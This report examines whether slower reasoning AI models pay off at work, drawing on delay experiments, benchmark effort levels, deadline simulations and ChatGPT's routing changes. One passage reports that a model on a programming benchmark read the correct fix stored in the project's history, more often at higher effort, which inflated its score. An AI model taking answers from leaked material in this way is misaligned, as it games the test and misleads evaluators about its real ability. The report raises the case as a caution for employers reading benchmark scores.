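A pause can improve checking only if people spend it on the problem. In Tan and colleagues' chat experiment, 140 people noticed a delay, but only 5 described using it productively, for example to plan the next query or reread the instructions. All five had waited 9 seconds. The true number is probably higher, because people were asked how the delay had affected them, not what they had done while waiting. Still, none of the paper's examples involves working out an answer to compare with the AI's, which is also harder to do for a slogan or an email than for a picture of a meal.

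In *Who Thinks First?*, Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of time from the effect of thinking. Their 398 participants wrote a short essay on the four-day working week. One group had no AI, and a second had a text-writing chatbot from the start. A third group could use this chatbot only once their draft contained a position and an argument for it. Each person in the fourth group got access after the same delay as a matched person in the third, regardless of what their own draft contained. Until the chatbot unlocked, the third and fourth groups could use an AI that coached them without writing the text.

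In the fourth group, the chatbot unlocked for 60 people before they finished. Only 22 of them had written a position and a supporting argument by then, and 16 still had an empty page. They may have been reading or thinking during the delay, but it had clearly not led many of them to write down a view.

All participants then judged eight AI-written passages without help. Half of the passages contained planted errors. Those who had to engage with the topic first took an average of 17.4 minutes, compared with 20.3 for those with only the delay and 22.2 for those who had the full chatbot from the start. Accuracy was between 62% and 66% in every group, with no significant differences. So engaging first made later checking faster but no more accurate. It also saved no time overall, because these participants had spent almost five minutes longer on the essay than those with immediate access.

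This is the most relevant of these experiments to a modern writing assistant, but Su and colleagues recruited the delay-only group later instead of assigning people to it at random. Because of a software fault, 14 of the group's 94 members also never got the chatbot. The passages came after the writing task, so the results don't show how well people checked the text they had asked for.

### Making people commit to an answer first

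An employer could fill empty pauses by requiring workers to make a provisional decision before they see the AI's suggestion. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested this in *Who Goes First?* (2022) with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. The radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Some saw the AI's results immediately, while others saw them only after making their own diagnosis, which they could then change.

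Radiologists who committed to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When the AI disagreed with them, they rarely changed their diagnosis and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. They found the AI less useful but did not take longer to complete the task.

The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, so ignoring it meant losing good advice. The result looks more like general resistance than careful checking. A person who has already written down an answer may defend it instead of working out why the AI disagrees. The effect sizes are uncertain because the study had only 19 participants, but they were professionals doing the kind of work they do every day, which makes the study more informative about workplaces than the experiments with crowdworkers.

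Designs that force people to think can also have no effect. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people made decisions about the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three such designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, and they were least successful with people who don't enjoy demanding thinking.

### Pausing before accepting the answer

A pause can also come after the answer appears. The person then knows what to check, but her own judgment may stay too close to the AI's answer, a tendency psychologists call anchoring.

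In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) gave crowdworkers different amounts of time to decide after seeing an AI's prediction. More time reduced anchoring on the prediction. In a second experiment, the researchers gave people more time for predictions in which the AI had low confidence, and showed them the confidence level. This helped people reject incorrect low-confidence predictions, but overall performance was about the same as with other ways of dividing the time.

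Designers call a deliberate slowdown that prompts reflection "positive friction". It can be a pause, a question or an extra step. *Better Slow than Sorry* (2025) proposes adding such prompts to conversations with AI, and reports that conversations with several of them were longer but more successful. Tan and colleagues cite a study in which coloured highlights marked doubtful claims in a text. People in that study skimmed if there was too little friction and were overburdened if there was too much.

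A question may work better than an empty pause because it directs attention to something specific. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review an AI's plan and draft for a writing task. Before they could accept the draft, some had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some had to do both, and the rest got no questions. Asking about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without increasing mental load. But people found the "what if" question more helpful, so choosing a design by user ratings would again have meant choosing the less effective one. Asking both may be no better than asking one, and could be worse.

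When an office worker has asked an AI for a letter, asking her a question such as "What has the AI assumed about the refund?" is therefore likely to be more useful than making her wait ten seconds before she can press "send". The question also doesn't slow down the AI's response.

### Unplanned waits of several minutes

The case that waiting improves checking is weakest for the long, unplanned waits that agents and heavy reasoning cause. The 5- and 8-minute lockouts in the 1971 study were about as long, but they came after each set of results, when people had something new to think about. Someone waiting for an agent may have nothing new to look at until it finishes, and most of the people Pu and colleagues interviewed switched to other work during such waits.

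A user who spends ten minutes on email while the agent works may remember less about the task when she returns. She then relies on the agent's report to remind her of the task as well as to give her the answer, which makes the answer harder to judge independently. Chen and colleagues found that people asked fewer follow-up questions after slow answers, so a long wait may also make her less likely to question the result.

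Before she leaves, she can avoid part of this problem by writing down what she expects, such as which supplier seems cheapest and why. This takes a minute and gives her something to compare with the report, however long the agent takes.

### Two claims handlers

Suppose an insurer's AI takes 30 seconds to recommend whether to pay a claim. A customer claims for a kitchen floor ruined by a burst pipe, and the policy covers sudden leaks but not slow ones. The AI recommends payment because it missed the old mould in one of the photographs, which is a sign of a slow leak.

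One handler looks through the photographs while she waits and writes "slow leak? send surveyor". The recommendation contradicts her note, so she looks again and finds that she was right about the mould. Her colleague has the same 30-second wait and spends it reading an email. He returns to a clear summary of a burst pipe that matches the customer's account, and approves the payment.

An example with invented numbers shows the difference. The AI is correct on 80 of 100 claims, and a handler who rejects a wrong recommendation always makes the right decision instead.

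| | Forms a view first | Reads email |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted, out of 80 | 76 | 78 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected, out of 20 | 12 | 6 |
| Right decisions, out of 100 | 88 | 84 |
| Waiting time used for email | 0 min | 50 min |

The first handler makes four more right decisions, while her colleague gets through 50 minutes of email. If a wrong decision costs the insurer or the customer thousands of pounds, the first handler's use of the time is clearly better. But if she also became more resistant to good advice, as the radiologists did, and overruled eight right recommendations instead of four, both handlers would make 84 right decisions.

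Her method also becomes less useful as the AI improves. If the AI were right about 95 claims in 100 and both handlers accepted and rejected recommendations at the same rates as in the table, she would make about 93 right decisions and he would make about 94. She would still catch twice as many mistakes as he would, but there would be few to catch and many more right recommendations that she could wrongly overrule. The insurer would then do better to ask for an independent view only on the kinds of claim that the AI often gets wrong.

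## When a slower model is worth deploying

An employer who is considering a slower reasoning model for some task can set out the case for it in five premises:

1. The slower model does better on this task.
2. The improvement is worth more than the extra waiting.
3. The answers arrive while people can still use them.
4. Workers will wait for the answers, or leave and come back.
5. Workers can tell a better answer from one that only took longer.

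If all five hold, the employer should deploy the model for that task. The same model may be wrong for another task, so the employer has to check all five again for each one. Some failures are easier to fix than others. If workers won't wait, the employer can change how it delivers the answer, but that won't help if the slower answer is no better.

### Does more reasoning help on this task?

The cleanest evidence comes from *Late but Valuable* (Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez, 2026), which compares one model with itself at different settings. The paper tested Claude Haiku 5.5 on 1,200 simulated decisions about laboratory samples, such as whether to accept a piece of optical fibre after a few noisy measurements. The best choice in each case can be calculated exactly, which makes it possible to measure how much value the model's choices lost. On a scale where accepting a good sample scores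 1 and accepting a bad one scores −1, the average loss was 0.268 without reasoning and 0.057 with reasoning at low effort.

In a related test with simpler choices, the typical answer took 2.06 seconds with reasoning and 0.88 without, so the extra wait of about a second seems worthwhile. Medium and high effort brought no detectable further improvement, but the slowest 1% of answers took more than 14.2 seconds at high effort, compared with 8.6 at low.

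Reasoning made less difference for a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which lost 0.062 in its fast mode and 0.047 with reasoning. That difference could be due to chance. Sonnet's fast mode did about as well as Haiku did with reasoning, so a better fast model is also worth trying if an employer is unhappy with the current one.

Benchmarks of other kinds of work give mixed results. *Argo-Bench* (2026) tests agents on the kind of data analysis that large companies do, and the GPT-6 and Claude models improved with every increase in effort. The step from high to extra high added between 1.9 and 11.5 points. In *CaveBench* (2026), models answered questions about physical apparatus from images, and in *LOLPlay* (2026) they played the video game League of Legends. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on mathematics, science and programming. The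 table shows one clear gain and four of the cases where more reasoning went with a lower score.

| Task | Model | Less reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical apparatus (*CaveBench*) | Sol | 59.5% (low) | 74.0% (high) |
| Physical apparatus (*CaveBench*) | Gemini | 15.5% (low) | 8.0% (high) |
| Company data (*Argo-Bench*) | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26.9 (medium) | 26.2 (high) |
| Work in a computer terminal (Sun and colleagues) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 76 of 89 (high) | 73 of 89 (extra high) |
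| Video game (*LOLPlay*) | GPT-6 Astra | 25.0% (low) | 16.7% (high) |

Several of these drops are small. GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 36 game tasks at low effort and 6 at high. At the higher setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed eight terminal tasks it had completed at the lower one and completed five it had failed, but it tried each task only once per setting. When Sun and colleagues repeated runs on another benchmark, such reversals occurred about as often as expected by chance. The results show that a higher setting can add nothing, but they don't prove that reasoning made these models worse.

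In the game, delay alone could hurt performance because the match continues while the model reasons. Astra's delay more than doubled between low and high effort. But Sol's delay was 8.9 seconds at low effort, 11.4 at medium and 10.3 at high, and its score also fell slightly. The game results therefore can't separate the effect of delay from the effect of reasoning.

Researchers call it "overthinking" when a model continues to reason after it stops helping. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) distinguishes wasteful overthinking, in which the model keeps a correct answer, from harmful overthinking, in which it replaces that answer with a wrong one. Both make people wait longer. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) found that longer reasoning lowered performance on some simple tasks. According to *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), overthinking begins at about 2,000 tokens on easy problems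 and 8,000 on hard ones. At Claude Sonnet 5's speed of 79 tokens a second, that would take about 25 and 100 seconds. These limits will differ between models, but a long wait is most likely to be wasted on a simple request.

High scores at high effort can also be misleading. One of Sun and colleagues' programming benchmarks stored the correct fix in the project's history. GPT-5.6 Sol read it in 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra high effort. When the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's score at extra high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. An employer who relied on the original score would overestimate how well the model handles new problems, which have no stored fix.

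METR, in its developer trial report, expects a trade-off between delay and reliability, and thinks the best balance plausibly depends on the domain and on how people use AI in place of their own labour. A general benchmark can't identify the best balance for a particular office, but the employer can test for it by running a few hundred past requests at each effort level and having experienced staff score the answers without knowing which level produced them. The sample has to be fairly large, since a rise from 80 right answers in 100 to 85 could easily be luck. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) recommends starting such a test at medium or high effort and going higher only if the gain justifies the added cost and delay.

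### Is the improvement worth the wait?

A more accurate model may waste time if most requests are easy. Suppose a department sends 100 requests a day. The fast model gets 90 right and the slow one 95, but the slow one takes two minutes longer each time. Staff would wait an extra 200 minutes a day to avoid five mistakes, or 40 minutes per mistake avoided. That is worthwhile if a mistake means a wrong payment, but not if it means a clumsy sentence that someone fixes in ten seconds.

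Sun and colleagues priced waiting by charging every second of generation at the average US wage of $33.54 an hour. At that rate, a 150-second wait costs $1.40. For GPT-5.6 Terra on the terminal tasks, waiting made up more than 80% of the total cost at every setting they compared, so an employer who looks only at the AI provider's bill misses most of the cost.

That share is an upper bound for many jobs, because it is calculated as if the person did nothing during the whole wait. A worker who answers emails while the model runs loses much less, as the break-even examples for time per accepted result showed.

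High reasoning effort can also waste money on easy tasks. Among tasks that a model solved at every effort level, the highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. But switching reasoning off doesn't reliably save money. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved both without reasoning and at low effort, it averaged 21.5 model calls without reasoning and 5.4 at low effort, and cost more than four times as much without reasoning. Extra calls can make an agent take longer to finish a job even when each response starts sooner.

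The best test is a small trial. For a few weeks, the employer randomly assigns requests to the fast or slow setting and records how much of people's time each request takes until they accept a result. The employer later checks a sample of the accepted results for mistakes. Adding the cost of missed mistakes to the cost of people's time gives a fairer comparison of the two settings than either cost alone.

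### Do the valuable answers arrive in time?

It seems reasonable to estimate the benefit of a slow model by multiplying the share of answers that arrive in time by the average value of an answer. If half the answers arrive in time, the employer would expect half the benefit of having them all on time.

Barazandeh and colleagues show why this can go badly wrong. They recorded how long Haiku took over another 1,200 decisions with reasoning switched on, then applied a deadline of 2.1 seconds. If an answer was late, the software rejected the sample. These are the results for the reasoning mode, with value measured as the gain over rejecting every sample:

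| | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of answers on time | 45% |
| Average value of all answers | 0.161 |
| Average value of on-time answers | 0.051 |
| Average value of late answers | 0.251 |
| Benefit per decision predicted from the averages | 0.073 |
| Benefit per decision actually delivered | 0.023 |

The late answers were worth about five times as much as those that met the deadline. Haiku sets its own amount of reasoning, and 96% of the answers that arrived in time had used no reasoning tokens. So the deadline removed most of the answers where the model had reasoned.

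Part of the gap exists because hard decisions take longer and also benefit more from a good answer. But when Barazandeh and colleagues averaged within groups of similar decisions, the predicted benefit was still about twice the actual benefit (0.047 against 0.023). The prediction also overestimated the advantage of reasoning in a repeat with 300 new decisions. The decisions were simulated and had unusually short deadlines, so the size of the error won't carry over to office work. But the same problem could appear wherever a model spends longer on harder requests and people can't wait.

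Reasoning answers are more likely to be late when the server is busy. In a separate test on a single graphics processor, Barazandeh and colleagues raised the number of simultaneous requests from 8 to 56. The share of reasoning answers that met a 45-second deadline fell from 79.2% to 1.4%, although the processor produced three times as many tokens a second in total. All the answers without reasoning were still on time. A system could therefore work well in a pilot with five users but fail when the whole company uses it at once.

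The employer should record both the arrival time and the quality of each answer during normal working hours. A report that 90% of safety warnings arrive on time is reassuring only if the other 10% are no more serious than those that do.

### Will people wait? The ChatGPT case

OpenAI has exposed far more people to slower models than any experiment has, though mostly outside work. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT began routing, which means automatically sending a reasoning model the questions that seemed hard. Sam Altman, OpenAI's CEO, said that use of reasoning models had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*.

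On 11 December 2025, OpenAI removed automatic routing for users on the free and low-price Go plans, who then got a fast model by default and had to select reasoning themselves. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) say the change was meant "to maximize choice". WIRED's article, *OpenAI Rolls Back ChatGPT’s Model Router System for Most Users*, cites one unnamed source who said the router had hurt ChatGPT's daily user numbers. It also quotes an executive at OpenRouter, which provides access to AI models, who calls 20 seconds of "thinking dots" not very engaging.

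The evidence that slow responses drive people away even from free help comes from one source, which gives no figures. If true, it would give employers reason to worry, but other explanations fit the same events. Reasoning models cost more to run, and free users bring in little money. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* describes the change as a way to save money that OpenAI could present as an improvement for users. The router also made mistakes. A software executive told Fortune (2025) that routing felt like magic when it worked and broken when it didn't.

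Some separate evidence suggests that users are impatient. In January 2026, OpenAI shortened the default thinking time of its GPT-5.2 reasoning model, explaining in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) that users preferred faster responses. Shorter thinking also saves money. User preference and cost probably both played a part, but which mattered more can't be determined from the published evidence.

Workers also have different reasons than consumers to wait for a slower model. Someone who wants a recipe can search the web instead. An employee has to finish the report, may have to answer for its mistakes, and gets paid while she waits, so she should be more patient with a slow tool that works well. But she may send forty requests a day, and she can choose the fastest setting for all of them. The number of people who open ChatGPT is also a poor measure of how much work they get done.

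OpenAI has since moved further from automatic routing, retiring it for Plus and Pro subscribers on 14 September 2026, though ChatGPT can still switch models for safety reasons. As of early December, OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* describes a menu where paying users choose how much the model thinks, from Instant upwards. Free and Go users get a fast default and can select Think for a harder question. The Business plan keeps an optional setting that adds reasoning automatically.

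An employer can tell whether its staff will wait for a slower model from how they use it. Clear signs of impatience would include cancelled requests, a drift towards the fastest setting, and frequent use of a button that cuts the reasoning short, such as the "Answer now" button ChatGPT has offered. For longer runs, the useful figure is how long a finished answer sits unread.

### Can workers tell which answer is better?

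Workers may overrate a slow answer because delay can seem like a sign of careful thought. Even if they judge the answer correctly, they can't tell whether the model needed to reason for so long. Sun and colleagues, who raise this problem, call reasoning effort a credence good, economists' term for a service whose buyer can't tell how much of it she needed, even afterwards. A driver whose car runs well after an expensive repair doesn't know whether a cheaper one would have been enough. Similarly, a worker who gets a good contract summary at maximum effort doesn't learn whether low effort would have produced one too.

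Personal experience is a weak basis for choosing a setting. A user who always picks the highest level because it usually works may never discover that a lower level would work as well without the three-minute wait each time.

The premise matters most when workers choose the setting and are also the last people to check the answer. It matters less for a programmer whose code has to pass a good set of tests, because the tests catch many mistakes whatever she thinks of the model. To measure workers' judgement, the employer can run the blind comparison described earlier with deliberate mistakes in some of the answers, and have an expert rate the answers too. If workers rarely find the mistakes, a model that makes fewer mistakes becomes more valuable, but the employer can't use workers' ratings to identify it.

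### Five ways to deploy a slow model

An employer doesn't have to replace a fast model with a slow one for every request.

| Option | Suits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Fast by default, slow on request | Mostly easy requests, with hard ones that workers recognise | Few people ask |
| Automatic routing | Mixed requests that workers can't sort | Wrong choices and waits of unpredictable length |
| Paid fast mode | Hard requests during which someone sits idle | Paying for speed that nobody uses |
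| Quick draft, then a checked answer | Tasks where a rough answer helps and mistakes are easy to undo | Acting on the draft |
| Background job with a notification | Long tasks with a distant deadline | Finding a misunderstanding hours later |

Offering a slower model **on request** helps only if people ask for it. Before OpenAI introduced routing, under 1% of free users used reasoning models, even though some of their questions must have been hard. A company can avoid this problem by setting a default model for each kind of task, so that staff don't have to choose one.

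Where a reliable automatic check exists, software can decide when to use the slower setting. Sun and colleagues started each task at the lowest effort and tried again at the highest only if the result failed the check. On the terminal tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 88.6% this way, compared with 83.0% at the highest effort alone, and cost 17.4% less. Some of the gain probably comes from having two attempts instead of one. A letter to a customer has no automatic check, so the worker has to read the quick version and decide whether it is good enough.

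Automatic routing spares workers from choosing between faster and slower models, but it is hard to do well. When Sun and colleagues let models choose their own effort level from the task description, the choices were not consistently better than random ones. The provider's interests may also differ from the user's. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*, some users suspected OpenAI of routing expensive requests to cheaper models. Employers may be tempted to do the same, since OpenAI has let workspace administrators redirect such requests to a smaller reasoning model. Anyone who relies on routing should check the quality of answers to requests that the router treats as easy.

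**Paid fast modes** shorten the wait without changing the model. Barazandeh and colleagues compared six combinations of model and setting on 480 decisions. With a deadline of 2.1 seconds, Sonnet 5.5 in its fast mode delivered the most value. With 4 seconds or more, Claude Opus 5.5 with accelerated output did best, at twice the price per token. But standard Opus was almost as good with 10 seconds or more, so paying extra for faster Opus output mattered only for deadlines between 4 and 10 seconds.

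For people who sit and wait, the wage gives a rough test of the price. OpenAI offers its Ultrafast version of GPT-6 Astra on a plan that costs $500 a month, $300 more than the next plan down. If speed were the only difference, it would have to save about nine hours of idle waiting a month at the average US wage. (The plan also includes more usage, so the real threshold is lower.)

**A quick draft followed by a checked answer** gives the worker something to start with. Since October 2026, GPT-6 in ChatGPT has been able to start answering while it is still thinking and add findings later. Barazandeh and colleagues simulated a stricter version, in which software requests a fast answer and a reasoning answer at once and uses the reasoning answer if it arrives by the deadline. Averaged over five deadlines, this beat the better of the two modes by only 0.008 per decision and cost 1.78 times as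 much as reasoning alone. A live test was inconclusive.

In the simulation, the software waited until the deadline before it acted, but a worker may send the draft as soon as she sees it. A correction that arrives 40 seconds later is then too late. Even if she waits, the draft may anchor her judgement. The display should mark the draft as unchecked and make later changes easy to see.

Background jobs remove most of the waiting if the worker has something else to do. OpenAI's Codex Cloud continues programming tasks while the user's computer is asleep. Its "dots", introduced in September 2026, are agents that work towards a goal between conversations and bring back results for review. The drawback is that the worker corrects mistakes later. An agent that misinterprets a request at 2 p.m. may work on the wrong thing until 4.

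### Four tasks

The following cases are illustrations. The evidence for them comes mostly from benchmarks and simulations, which didn't involve doctors or lawyers.

| Task | Time available | Sensible choice | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code completion | Under a second | Fast model, no reasoning | Suggestions that appear before the next keystroke |
| Clinician's order | Under a minute | Quick check, then a slower one | Serious warnings that arrive after the signature |
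| Contract review | An hour or more | Reasoning model, with a notification | Planted problems that the lawyer and the AI find together |
| Overnight analysis | Until morning | Background job at high effort | Mornings with a usable result |

A slower model is not worth deploying for code completion because its suggestions would arrive too late, even if the other premises hold. Haiku's 0.88 seconds without reasoning would already be too slow for many pauses in typing, and a paid fast mode is unlikely to make a reasoning model fast enough. A slower model can still review a whole function after the programmer has finished it.

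A doctor who signs an antibiotic order after 40 seconds needs the first checks, such as those for allergies and the usual dose, within a few seconds. A slower reasoning model can start at the same time and check the order against the patient's kidney function, other drugs and recent test results. If it finishes after the doctor has signed, any warning should go to the pharmacist.

A late answer is more dangerous in the hospital than in the laboratory simulation because the hospital order goes ahead by default. In the simulation, the software discarded the sample when an answer was late, which was wasteful but safe. When Barazandeh and colleagues rescored their results as if late answers led to acceptance, lateness became far more harmful. So the hospital has a reason to hold a small group of high-risk orders until the slow check is complete.

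Contract review suits a slow model much better. Suppose a lawyer needs 50 minutes to review a supply contract. In a test on old contracts, the fast setting finds 15 of 20 planted problems in 20 seconds, and the slow one finds 18 in four minutes. The slow setting would add less than four minutes to her work even if she sat idle, and she can use that time to start reading and form her own view. It makes sense to use the slow setting by default, since she can't know in advance which contracts contain problems. A fast setting is better for short follow-up questions, such as which clause limits liability.

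She also has to check what the model reports. If each problem comes with the clause number and the exact wording, she can confirm it in seconds, but this doesn't help her find problems the model missed. The planted problems test whether the model misses any, so the company should repeat the test when it changes the model or the effort level.

A slow model takes up almost none of an analyst's working time if it runs overnight, so valuing a ten-hour wait at the average wage, or $335, would overstate its cost. A paid fast mode is worth buying only if the job might otherwise not finish before the analyst arrives in the morning. The *Argo-Bench* results support using high or extra-high effort with the GPT-6 and Claude models for such work, but not maximum effort with every model. Qwen 3.8 Max scored lower at high effort than at medium, and 65 of its runs filled its context window, which happens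 sooner with longer reasoning.

A misunderstanding in the first few minutes is the most likely reason for an overnight run to be wasted. Before she goes home, the analyst can run the same request at low effort on a small part of the data and check that the model uses the right columns and dates. The full job should save interim results, so that if it stops at 2 a.m. she has something to work with at 9.
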